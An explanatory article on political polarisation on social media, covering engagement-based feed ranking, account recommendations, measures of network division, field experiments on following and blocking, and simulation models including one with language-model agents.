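# Political polarisation on social media and the price of bipartisanship

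## Camps, feeds and accounts in between

Political polarisation on social media is the tendency of people who discuss politics online to form opposing camps, each of which mostly follows and reposts its own side. In the United States, the setting for much of the research, one camp is broadly liberal and the other broadly conservative. Researchers have also studied what happens to people who belong to neither camp or keep contacts in both.

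Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discourse on Social Media*, found that Twitter (now X) accounts sharing news from both political sides held less central positions in the network and received fewer retweets and likes than accounts that kept to one side. They called this disadvantage the price of bipartisanship. A user might share two articles about the same gun-control vote, one from the liberal-leaning New York Times and one from the conservative-leaning Fox News. A follower who liked the first may not want the second, people whose audiences expect news from one side may not repost either, and the platform's software may not put the posts where people can see them.

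### What decides which posts a user sees

Whether the teacher's posts reach anyone depends on whom people follow, which accounts the platform suggests to them, and how it orders the posts they see.

When a user follows an account on X, the account's updates appear in the user's Home timeline, according to X's *Account Recommendations*. Following is one-way, so an account can have a thousand followers without following any of them back. (A Facebook friendship needs the consent of both people, though Facebook users can also follow Pages.) These follows form the follower network, a directed graph in which each link runs from a follower to the account it follows. Posts travel in the opposite direction, from the followed account to the follower. Roughly speaking, an account is central in this network if many accounts follow it and many others follow those in turn, because followers who repost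 its posts can bring them to more readers.

Platforms also recommend accounts to users, which the technical literature calls link recommendation. X's "Who to Follow" feature gathers candidate accounts using data such as the user's phone contacts, likes, reposts and location. It then filters them and ranks the rest by how likely the user is to follow them and engage with them. Facebook's equivalent starts with friends of friends and members of shared groups, then ranks them by how likely the user is to interact with their profiles, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*. A suggestion changes the network only if the user accepts it. The new link then looks like any other, so a map of the follower network doesn't show whether the user found the account alone or picked it from a list of suggestions.

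Feed ranking then chooses and orders the posts a user sees. For posts from a user's own connections, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the software collects everything recent from the user's friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts the collection to about 500 posts. Larger models predict how the user will respond to each post, and the software turns the predictions into a score and sorts by it. X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't, and a neural network ranks them, according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*.

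The follower network records which accounts a person has subscribed to, while software selects what appears in the feed. Two people who follow the same 300 accounts can therefore see different posts on the same evening, and a stranger with no link to the teacher may still come across the Fox article. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls posts from accounts that a user has friended or followed "connected content" and everything else "unconnected content". In the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on content from friends. Short videos by strangers, chosen by recommendation software, have largely replaced friends' posts. These percentages understate the share of connected content, since people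 also follow celebrities, newspapers and shops. Even so, a researcher who knows only whom a person follows knows much less about what that person saw than about what they could have seen.

Even a feed limited to followed accounts no longer depends only on whom a user follows. X's second tab, Following, leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow. Since November 2025 the company's AI system, Grok, has ranked the posts there by engagement and relevance, though users can still switch to chronological order, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reported. In July 2026 X also changed its code to give priority to posts from mutual followers, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. A link in the network can therefore both make a post available and raise its rank.

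Feeds also affect whom users follow. When a user likes a post in the feed, X can use that like in its next account suggestions, and a user who sees the teacher's post in For You may follow the teacher immediately. These follows change the network that later feeds draw on, so it is hard to tell from two finished camps how they formed.

### Engagement and why platforms predict it

Engagement is the user activity that a platform records, such as likes, reposts, replies, clicks and time spent. Both furious and grateful replies under the teacher's Fox link count as engagement.

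Platforms would like to know which posts people find worthwhile, but they can't observe this directly. They could ask users after every post, but Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, knew of no platform that does. Companies use engagement as a stand-in, which they collect from everyone continuously without any extra effort from users.

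Advertising also gives platforms a reason to hold users' attention. Facebook and Instagram are free to use and earn their money from ads. Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the number of people who see an ad, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click or a purchase. Either way, the company is selling its users' attention, so it has more to sell when its feed holds that attention.

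The software has to choose posts before the user has reacted to them, so it predicts the reactions. In the code that X released in May 2026, a model estimates the probability that a given viewer will like, repost or reply to a post, along with a dozen or so other actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. Because the estimates are specific to each viewer, the teacher's Fox article may score well for one follower and badly for another who has muted similar accounts before.

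Engagement takes several forms, which don't always rise and fall together. When YouTube changed its recommendations in 2012 to maximise the time people spent watching, the number of video views fell. When Facebook gave priority to comments and other interactions in 2018, time on the platform fell. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe both episodes as signs of a trade-off between how intensely people use a platform and how long they can keep it up. A claim that a change to a feed reduces engagement is therefore incomplete without the kind of engagement.

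### Three meanings of polarisation

Political scientists use "polarisation" for at least three conditions, which *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) defines.

Ideological polarisation is distance between opinions. Two groups are polarised in this sense if they want very different policies on guns, taxes or abortion. They are more polarised if their views cluster at opposite ends of the scale, which *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) includes in its definition.

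Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for warmth towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard index is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other, so a person who rates their own party 70 and the other 40 scores 30. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an American experiment, participants began with an average index of 53.4 among Democrats and 45.1 among Republicans. The index can fall even when people like the other party no better than before. If the person in the example cools towards their own party from 70 to 55 and still rates the other 40, the index drops from 30 to 15. Careful studies therefore report the two ratings separately as well.

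Structural polarisation is the degree to which a network splits into camps with many links within them and few between them. Researchers can compute it from a platform's records of follows or reposts alone. Those records contain no feeling-thermometer ratings, so a study of affective polarisation normally needs a survey.

A small example shows how these can change separately. Ten people argue about gun control. Five place themselves at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and five at 80. Each follows two people who agree with them and two who do not, so 20 of the 40 follows cross the divide. They rate their own side at 70 on the thermometer and the other side at 40. Then everyone drops the two opponents and follows their two remaining allies instead. None of the 40 follows now crosses the divide, so structural polarisation is at its maximum, but the opinions are still 60 points apart and the gap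 in warmth is still 30. Next, a bitter election campaign pushes the rating of the other side down from 40 to 15. The gap in warmth rises to 55, while everyone's opinions and follows stay the same.

Published measures do not always follow these distinctions. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of computational definitions, gives a formula for polarisation that adds up the distance in belief between every pair of connected users and divides by the square of the number of users. For the ten people at the start, the result is 20 cross-cutting follows times 60 points, divided by 100, or 12. After the great unfollowing it is zero, because the only people still connected agree with each other. The survey's definition also requires the network to fragment into communities, but a group that has split completely would still not count as polarised, because its score is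 zero. A report that a platform "reduced polarisation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used.

### Echo chambers and the accounts between them

Most of the terms used to describe the camps, some of which are also used loosely in everyday speech, depend on the leaning score, a number that places an account, a post or a news source between two political sides. For news sites, Garimella and colleagues used scores from 0 to 1 for the share of a site's Facebook audience that identified as conservative, so a low score marks a liberal outlet and a high score a conservative one.

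An echo chamber, as those researchers used the term, is a situation in which the content a user receives has the same political leaning as the content the user shares. Homophily is the broader tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Two Democrats who follow each other and post only about roses are an example of homophily, but they are not in a political echo chamber. Similarity between connected users also doesn't prove that they sought each other out. The platform may have introduced them, or one may have come to share the other's views after years of reading them.

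An account is partisan if the content it shares leans, on average, to one side beyond a stated threshold, and bipartisan otherwise. Suppose the teacher's two outlets score 0.2 and 0.8 and the teacher links to them equally often. The average is 0.5, so if accounts below 0.3 or above 0.7 count as partisan, the teacher is bipartisan. An account that links only to a middle-of-the-road outlet with a score of 0.5 gets the same label, though its followers have a rather different experience. The label also doesn't measure party membership or private conviction, so a teacher labelled bipartisan could still vote a straight ticket.

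"Bridging account" is the broadest of these terms and covers any account that connects the camps. An account can do this through what it shares, as with the teacher, or through whom it addresses. For example, a senator who posts only her own party's material but replies to the other party's voters connects the camps, even if her replies are hostile. An account can also bridge through its audience, when people from both camps repost its posts. An account may bridge in only one of these ways, and there is no reason to expect the same penalty or reward for each.

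### What produces the camps, and what it costs to work against them

The first step is to find out how much each process contributes to the camps. People may mostly follow their own side because they prefer its company. Suggestions based on friends of friends may keep offering them similar accounts. Or they may follow some opponents but rarely see their posts because the ranking places them too low. The answer matters because a company can change its suggestions or its ranking formula more easily than its users' tastes. If the division comes mostly from users' own choices, a new formula might change what they see for a while but leave the network much as it was.

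The other question is what accounts and platforms lose by bridging the two camps. An account that engages with both may lose followers, reposts and a central place in the network. A platform that promotes such accounts, or suggests links between the camps, may lose engagement and, with it, some advertising income. The two losses need not occur together. Readers who would never choose to follow the teacher might still be content to see the teacher's posts in their feeds, in which case the platform could promote those posts and lose little. Companies also accept some losses of engagement. The court in the Meta case found that people spend somewhat more time on Facebook when it shows them no ads, but Meta still shows ads because they pay for the service.

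Filling a feed with posts from the other camp necessarily makes the feed less one-sided, but the gap on the feeling thermometer may stay the same or even widen. To work out how much engagement a platform loses by reducing polarisation, researchers have to measure engagement and a specified kind of polarisation under the same change to the platform.

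## How users' own choices divide the follower network

A network can look divided because one side is larger. If nine users in ten are Democrats, most of a Democrat's links will go to other Democrats even when everyone follows accounts at random. Researchers need a measure that accounts for group size before they can study what divides a follower network.

### Measuring the split

Modularity compares the share of links inside each camp with the share expected by chance. Ignoring the direction of links, suppose a network has two equal camps, with 4 links inside each camp and 2 between them. These 10 links have 20 ends, and each camp holds 10 of the ends, 8 from its internal links and 2 from the links between camps. If the ends paired up at random, the chance that both ends of a link fell in the first camp would be about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The actual share is 4 links out of 10, or 0.4. Both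 camps exceed chance by the same amount, so the modularity is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3.

A network scores about zero if its links form regardless of camp. Two equal camps with no links between them score 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, the maximum for two camps. Networks with more groups can score higher.

The random-walk controversy score, which Garimella and colleagues proposed in earlier work, measures how hard it is to get from one camp to the other along the links. Each walk starts at a random account, moves to one of its contacts, then to one of that account's contacts, and so on until it reaches one of the best-connected accounts in either camp. After many walks, the researcher works out what share of those ending in each camp also began there. The score is the probability that two walks, one ending in each camp, both began in the camp where they ended, minus the probability that both began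 in the opposite camp. If 90 per cent of the walks ending in each camp also began there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. If half did, it is zero.

Both measures can give high values for networks with no camps. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight such scores on 203 Twitter networks, in which a link meant one user had reposted another on a given topic. They shuffled each network so that every account kept its number of links but got new partners at random. The network around a 2015 British election debate had a random-walk score of 0.57, and its shuffled versions still averaged 0.27. A 2019 Finnish network around the hashtag #translaw scored 0.68, while its shuffled versions averaged 0.74.

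Researchers often don't know the camps in advance, so they use software to look for the two large groups with the fewest links between them. The software will find two such groups in almost any network, especially when most accounts have only a few links. The average network in the study had about 4,000 accounts with three links each, and networks with fewer than four links per account still scored about 0.45 after shuffling. Very popular accounts also distort the random-walk score, because a walk that starts near one tends to end there before it can reach the other camp.

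Salloum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score of the shuffled versions from the real one. The British debate then scores 0.30 and the Finnish network −0.06, so the Finnish one is no more divided than chance would make it. They compared the scores with labels based on reading the posts, which classed about 47 per cent of the networks as polarised. The correction made all eight scores 38 to 220 per cent better at distinguishing polarised networks from the rest, and even the weakest corrected score did better than the best uncorrected one. The labels depend on a researcher's judgement of a sample of posts, so they may be wrong. Even so, an uncorrected score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the score of a shuffled network.

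### Why reposts, follows and mentions give different answers

The result also depends on which action counts as a link. Michael Conover and colleagues showed this in *Political Polarization on Twitter* (2011), using more than 250,000 posts from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. They drew one network of who reposted whom and another of who mentioned whom. The repost network split into a left-wing and a right-wing camp with very few links between them. In the mention network, most users belonged to one large group that mixed the two sides.

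Reposts were still politically divided ten years later. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, collected more than 500 million posts about the 2020 presidential election and mapped reposts among the best-connected 1 per cent of users. Software grouped these users into communities using only the repost links. In every quarter from March to December 2020, one of the two largest communities leaned left and the other leaned right. On a scale from −3 for the extreme left to 3 for the extreme right, the average user scored about −1 in the left-leaning community, while the average in the right-leaning one ranged from 1.4 to 1.75.

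Moderately left-leaning users took 89.6 per cent of their reposted news from left-of-centre outlets and 4.3 per cent from right-of-centre ones. Moderately right-leaning users were less one-sided, taking 23.4 per cent from left-of-centre outlets. These percentages somewhat overstate how closely users' leanings match those of their news sources, because Li and colleagues had classified the users by the leaning of the same reposts. The study also reports modularity values of 0.561 for news outlets and 0.542 for politicians, but those networks link two accounts when the same people repost both. The values therefore measure audience overlap and can't be used as the modularity of a follower network.

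People usually repost what they agree with, because a repost shows someone else's words to their own followers, while a mention only addresses somebody. In *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) studied 3 million US-related posts from 2020. They found that contact between the parties depended heavily on the topic and that charged political events prompted much of it. Democrats crossed party lines slightly more often than Republicans, but when they did, they were often more negative and less constructive than with fellow Democrats. A mixed mention network may therefore be full of arguments. As Salloum and colleagues point out, scores like modularity make sense as measures of polarisation only when a link represents something friendly, such as support or agreement.

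A follow is harder to interpret than a repost. A campaign worker may follow the opposing candidate to monitor her, and a local reporter may follow everyone on the city council, but neither would necessarily repost what they read. A follow also lasts until someone removes it, while a repost records a choice about one post on one day. *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter* (2017) tracked the two separately. What people repost can change while the follower network stays the same, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

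### Whom people follow back

Follower links between people of the same party don't prove that users choose whom to follow by party, since party correlates with age, race, home town and hobbies. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* by approaching people at random.

Researchers built eight Twitter accounts that looked human and had the same description, except for the party the owner favoured and how strongly. The more strongly partisan accounts had a candidate's name in the profile name and a campaign picture in the background. Each account started with about 1,000 politically neutral followers and reposted ten political posts from its own side. The researchers then picked users who had reposted Fox News or MSNBC, estimated each user's party from the news sites the user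 shared, and randomly assigned which kind of account would follow each user. They then recorded who followed back.

Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.1 to 13.5. These figures imply that about 14 per cent of users followed back an account from their own party and about 5 per cent one from the other, so most users did not follow back in either case. Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side equally, and how strongly the account supported its party made no clear difference.

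The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped their accounts from following anyone else after two days, when they had reached 842. That was enough to establish a large effect, but not to measure it precisely. The participants were people who repost political news, and they probably care more about party than most users do.

Because the accounts reposted partisan news, users might have followed them back for the news rather than to connect with the person. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, tested this with 3,013 users in early 2023, using some accounts that looked human and others whose profiles identified them as bots. In an earlier survey, people had seen no clear difference in how informative the two kinds would be. The follow-back rate for human-looking accounts was 17.9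 percentage points higher when the account shared the user's party than when it favoured the opposing party. For declared bots, the difference was only 4.7 points. People did want news that suited their politics, but they cared considerably more about connecting with someone from their own side.

The same experiment also included politically neutral accounts. When the accounts looked human, users followed back their own party 8.1 percentage points more often than a neutral account and the other party 9.9 points less often. Attraction to one's own party and avoidance of the other therefore mattered about equally. In a follow-up survey that asked 990 Twitter users what they would do, avoidance was clearly stronger, at 20.5 points against 6.2 for attraction. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant among respondents who had reposted Fox News or MSNBC. Less political users may avoid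 opponents without being especially keen on allies.

These experiments all tested how people respond to a stranger who follows them first. People follow many accounts, such as those of politicians and newspapers, without being followed first. The experiments show that party affects who becomes connected, but the threefold preference may not apply to every follow.

### Blocking and unfollowing

A user who ignores a new follower can still follow back later. Blocking is more final because it keeps the account's posts out of the user's timeline and prevents the account from following the user. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024), Martel, Mosleh and colleagues ran two experiments much like the follow-back study but also counted blocks.

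In the first, ten partisan accounts followed 2,010 users in December 2020. Users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. This ratio is much larger than the threefold effect on following back, partly because hardly anybody blocks their own side. In percentage points, party affected the two decisions by similar amounts in this experiment, 5.7 for blocking and 4.8 for following back.

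The second experiment, in spring 2022, added neutral accounts. Users were about 4.3 times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account, and they blocked fellow partisans no less often than neutral accounts. Blocking therefore reflected only avoidance of opponents, while following back had also reflected attraction to fellow partisans.

Democrats were much more selective than Republicans in whom they blocked. In the first experiment, they were 26 times as likely to block a Republican account as a Democratic one, while Republicans were about three times as likely to block a Democratic account as a Republican one. Differences in what the accounts posted probably explain much of this gap. The accounts reposted news outlets and politicians on their own side, and the Republican accounts' reposts scored lower for quality and higher for toxicity and political slant. When Martel and colleagues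 showed profiles without posts to 606 people in a survey experiment, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Respondents were still about three times as likely to block an opponent's account as a neutral one.

Across this survey and a nearly identical one, the 96 respondents who chose to block someone mostly seemed to be clearing unwanted posts from their feeds. Their most common reason, given by 27 per cent, was that they never wanted to see what the account posted. Only 5 per cent mainly wanted to keep their own posts from it. The group is small, but the answers suggest that people would still block accounts even if the parties came to dislike each other less.

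Users also cut existing links. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that Twitter users are much less likely to unfollow an account that follows them back. Because people more often follow back their own side, links within a party are more likely to be mutual, and so more likely to last. The earlier research also found that people say they would be more willing to drop a friend for posting misinformation if the friend is from the other party, and that liberals report more political unfriending than conservatives. These two findings rely on self-reports, which may differ from what people do.

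Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, used a model to see how far selective unfollowing could divide a network. They placed 100 simulated users in a random network with 400 follows and gave each user an opinion between −1 and 1. A user sees the ten latest posts from followed accounts. Posts within 0.4 of the user's opinion shift it towards them. Posts further away don't change it, but the user sometimes unfollows whoever shared one and follows somebody else instead. In a typical run, a user at 0.2 who sees a single post at 0.5 moves halfway, to 0.35. If the post is at −0.5, the user stays at 0.2 and may unfollow the person who shared it.

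The simulated network usually split into two separate groups whose members held similar opinions. Influence alone could divide opinions but did not change the network, and unfollowing alone took a very long time to split it, but the two together split it quickly. How users replaced the accounts they dropped made little difference to the end result, and even random choice produced the two groups. When the replacements were accounts that had recently posted something the user agreed with, as a recommendation system might suggest, the split happened more than twice as fast.

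The model's rules make some of this inevitable, because simulated users unfollow only accounts that disagree with them. The research on unfollowing also found that real users drop accounts that post too much at once or repeat what they already get elsewhere, which would remove links inside the camps as well. The model shows that selective unfollowing can divide a network without account recommendations, but it can't show how quickly this happens on a real platform.

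### How a preference grows into separate camps

Even a person with a modest preference for their own side can end up following almost nobody on the other side, because the people they already follow affect whom they come across next. Two people with a shared contact tend to become connected, which is called triadic closure. If Ann follows Bob and Bob follows Carla, Ann may come across Carla through Bob's reposts or a suggestion from the platform.

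A shared contact makes some difference even without these extra chances to meet. In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) report an experiment on X in which their accounts got ordinary users to follow them back, then followed those users' followers. Some of these followers could see on the account's profile that they had a contact in common. For others, the researchers had removed the connection beforehand. Seeing one shared contact raised the chance of a follow-back by 35 per cent. In existing networks, people with a shared contact show a much stronger tendency to be connected, so shared interests and repeated encounters probably account for much of the difference.

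Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, modelled how closure and homophily act together. Users in the model never change sides. At each step, a random user meets a candidate, who is either a contact of a contact or someone picked from the whole network. The user is more likely to accept a candidate from their own side. After accepting, the user drops an existing link at random, which keeps the number of links constant.

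Take two camps of equal size whose members accept their own side three times as readily as the other, roughly the preference in the follow-back experiment. At first, half of all links cross the divide. Suppose that users meet new people only through their contacts:

1. Half of the candidates come from the user's own side. Because users accept these three times as readily, 75 per cent of new links stay within a camp.
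2. Once new links have replaced the old ones, 75 per cent of all links are internal. A contact's contact can be on the user's side in two ways: both links stay inside the camp, or the first crosses the divide and the second crosses back. The chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent.
3. Users now meet more of their own side and still prefer them three to one. Of the next links, 83 per cent are internal.
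4. With 83 per cent of links internal, 72 per cent of candidates come from the user's own side, and so do 89 per cent of the accounts that users accept.

The process continues until no links connect political opponents. Users' preference for like-minded people does not grow during this time, and they would still accept some opponents if they met any.

Complete separation requires all new links to come through contacts, which is unrealistic. If half of the candidates come from the whole network, the same equations give about 82 per cent internal links in the long run, and if a fifth do, about 91 per cent. With no triadic closure, the share stays at 75 per cent, which is equal to the preference.

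Triadic closure divides the network further only if users also prefer contacts on their own side. In the second step, 75 per cent of links were internal, but only 62.5 per cent of the contacts' contacts were on the user's side, so the network would become more mixed if users accepted everyone they met this way. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves more generally that, in a network with homophily, closing triangles improves integration in absolute terms, but less than adding the same number of links at random. Critics and defenders of friend-of-friend links could therefore both be right, if the critics are comparing them with random introductions and the defenders with the existing network.

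Asikainen and colleagues also used their model to estimate how strongly people must prefer their own side to produce the divisions seen in a real network. Among American political blogs collected in 2005, about nine in ten links led to a blog on the same side. If triadic closure played no part, bloggers would have needed to prefer their own side by about ten to one to produce this pattern. If every link came through an existing contact, about two to one would have been enough. The actual preference was presumably somewhere between, but a snapshot of the network doesn't record how each link began. The estimates also assume that the network had stopped changing and that nothing else was affecting it. Still, the wide range suggests that the share of same-side links is not a direct measure of how strongly people prefer their own side.

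For some combinations of preference, closure and group size, the model has more than one stable outcome, and the order of events can determine which one a network reaches. A network can therefore stay divided after the preference that divided it has weakened. If real networks behave the same way, a change that would have kept a new platform mixed may do little once its users have divided.

### Camps in a simulated platform

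The users in these models follow a fixed formula, but Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to make users' decisions. They created 500 simulated users, or agents, from the profiles of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The profiles included age, income, religion and party, and the language model added details such as a job and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen agents could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The language model made each choice based on a description of the agent and the material the agent saw.

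The agents soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E-I index, which is the number of links between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. For the network of 10 links at the start of this section, it is (2 − 8) / 10, or −0.6. The simulated follower network averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92 per cent of follows stayed within a group. The most popular tenth of users had between 75 and 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

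Larooij and Törnberg conclude that camps can form without recommendation algorithms or any optimisation for engagement. Their main simulation doesn't quite test this, because it included a simple form of engagement ranking. Each agent saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from strangers, and the software favoured strangers' posts that had already attracted many reposts. A second version of the platform is better evidence, because it showed the strangers' posts in chronological order. The average follower count of the most popular account fell from 203 to 56, which suggests that engagement ranking had helped to create stars in the simulation, but the division between the parties did not shrink.

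Other changes to the simulated platform also had little effect on the division between the camps, including showing agents more posts from the other party and hiding biographies when agents decided whom to follow. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning helped most, moving the index to −0.74, but about 87 per cent of follows still stayed within a group. One of the five runs without any changes had also reached −0.74.

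The agents' behaviour fits the field experiments, but they may not be reliable stand-ins for people. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how Democrats and Republicans behave. When a prompt describes an agent as a Republican, the model may reproduce a stereotype rather than what the survey respondent would have done. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad results with a Llama model and with DeepSeek-R1, so the camps are not a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But all three models could share the same stereotypes because they were trained on similar text.

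Language models may also have their own tendencies in how they choose links. *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* describes a test for one of these, in which researchers give models an artificial network of 50 nodes in two clusters and ask them to choose new links. The researchers then compare those choices with random ones to see whether the models favour nodes with many shared contacts. If they do, a simulation may produce triadic closure even if the people it represents would not.

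The simulation shows that agents making plausible choices about what to repost and whom to follow can be enough to divide a network. The evidence that people make such choices must come from the experiments on following and blocking. We can't tell from either source how much of the division on an actual platform comes from users' choices, since the experiments observed single decisions and the simulation had no real users. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point, and they didn't model whether users would enjoy the altered platforms or keep using them. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users more narrowly, to compare several possible changes before anyone tries them on people, because field experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

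## How account recommendations reshape the follower network

In the model by Asikainen and colleagues, a modest preference for one's own side led to complete separation when users met new people only through their existing contacts. Account recommendations could push a platform towards that outcome, since many recommended accounts come from the user's existing circle. Recommendations could also introduce users to accounts they would not otherwise find. Which effect is stronger depends on how the platform picks the accounts and which suggestions users accept.

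### How a platform picks accounts to suggest

According to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, Instagram gathers followers of the accounts a user already follows, accounts popular in the user's region, and accounts related to topics the user has recently engaged with. It then estimates how likely the user is to follow each account and how likely the account is to follow back. The inputs include the number of mutual friends and how long the suggested account has been following the user.

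Facebook predicts whether a user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it. For users in the United States, Meta lists the ratio of mutual friends to total friends among the inputs. Twenty mutual friends can therefore count for more between two people with 100 friends each than between two people with 2,000 each.

The platforms also use the results of earlier suggestions to choose new ones. X sets the number of candidate accounts it keeps from each source based on how well that source has performed before. Facebook considers how many friend requests the suggested person has accepted and declined, and Instagram uses dismissed suggestions to improve later ones.

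A system that learns this way can come to favour a user's own side without knowing anyone's party. Suppose it suggests ten Democrats and ten Republicans to a Democrat, and she follows three of the Democrats and one of the Republicans. The accounts she followed probably share more contacts and interests with her than the ones she ignored, so her next suggestions may lean further towards Democrats. None of the companies' descriptions lists political leaning as an input, but a person's follows and likes reveal a lot about it. The descriptions don't give the weights of the inputs, so we can't tell from them how strong this effect is.

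### A model with shared contacts and similar opinions

On a real platform, people who share many contacts often hold similar opinions too, so it is hard to separate the effects of shared contacts from those of similar opinions. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) built a model that let them vary each separately. Every simulated user has an opinion on a single topic, which can be positive, negative or neutral (zero). With the researchers' chosen settings, opinions stay between −10 and 10.

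In each round, every user receives one suggested contact. The probability that a particular candidate is the one suggested is

P = ρH + (1 − ρ)S

where H is the candidate's opinion similarity to the user and S is their structural similarity, which depends on the number of contacts they share. The weight ρ runs from 0, when only shared contacts matter, to 1, when only opinions do.

H is 1/d^β, where d is the distance between the user's opinion and the candidate's, divided by the total of these values for all candidates. S is the number of shared contacts raised to the power η, again divided by the total for all candidates. The exponents β and η set how strongly the software favours the most similar candidates. The model also adds a little noise so that people with no shared contacts still have some chance of being recommended, but the example below leaves it out.

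Suppose Ann's opinion is 2 and there are three candidates. Both exponents are 1, and ρ is 0.75.

| Candidate | Opinion | Distance from Ann | Shared contacts | H | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 1 | 57% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Ella | 4 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 37.5% | 31% |
| Frank | −2 | 4 | 4 | 14% | 50% | 23% |

The value of 1/d is 1 for Dev, 0.5 for Ella and 0.25 for Frank. These add up to 1.75, so Dev's H is 1/1.75, or 57 per cent. Dev has one of the eight shared contacts, so his S is 12.5 per cent. His overall chance is 0.75 × 57 + 0.25 × 12.5, or about 46 per cent.

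Raising both exponents to 3 increases Dev's chance to 66 per cent and leaves Ella with 16 per cent and Frank with 18 per cent. If only opinions counted, Frank's chance would now be about 1 per cent. He is on the other side, and he remains a realistic suggestion almost entirely because he and Ann have four contacts in common.

Ann always accepts the suggestion and then drops one of her existing contacts at random, so the total number of links stays the same. Dantas Franco and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people can pay attention to only a limited number of contacts, however many they have.

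Once everyone has had a turn, all users update their opinions at the same time:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × the average of tanh(0.3 × contact's opinion)

The tanh function limits each contact's influence to between −1 and 1, however extreme that contact's opinion is. The factor of 0.99 makes opinions fade slowly towards neutral when nobody reinforces them. If all of Ann's contacts hold an opinion of 3, hers rises from 2 to about 2.05. If half are at 3 and half at −2, it falls to about 1.99. It rises slightly even if all her contacts are at 1, so people on her own side can make her more extreme even when they are more moderate than she is.

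With random account suggestions, everyone eventually ends up on the same side, with an opinion close to 10 or −10. Dantas Franco and colleagues measure polarisation by the standard deviation of opinions, which is zero in this case because everyone agrees. They therefore also report the average distance from neutral, which they call radicalisation, and the number of disconnected pieces in the network.

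### When similar suggestions divide users

Both kinds of similarity could polarise the simulated users. When opinions had more weight than shared contacts, users split suddenly, at exponents near 1, into two groups of roughly equal size with no links between them. When shared contacts had more weight, users polarised only at higher exponents, and the network broke into one large majority and many small opposing communities. The standard deviation was lower in this case because the majority outnumbered everyone else.

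Recommending accounts based on both similar opinions and shared contacts could keep the network together. Dantas Franco and colleagues made the software strongly favour similar opinions but depend only weakly on shared contacts, with η below 1. For values of ρ between about 0.5 and 0.75, two camps formed but remained linked, and opinions were less extreme than at higher or lower values of ρ. The update formula suggests that contacts with opposing views moderate a user's opinion. It settles at about 9.9 if all of the user's contacts share it, but at about 4.3 if only three-quarters do and the rest hold the exact opposite.

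Much of the benefit may come from introducing people almost at random, so the result is not a defence of ordinary friend-of-friend suggestions. Opinions were least extreme when η was below 0.4, and at such low values the number of shared contacts hardly matters. With noise of 0.001 and η equal to 1, a candidate with one shared contact has about 1,000 times the structural score of a candidate with none, but only about 8 times the score when η is 0.3. The supplement by Dantas Franco and colleagues supports this reading. When ρ was above 0.65, opinions were least extreme if η was negative, which means the software favoured candidates with fewer shared contacts.

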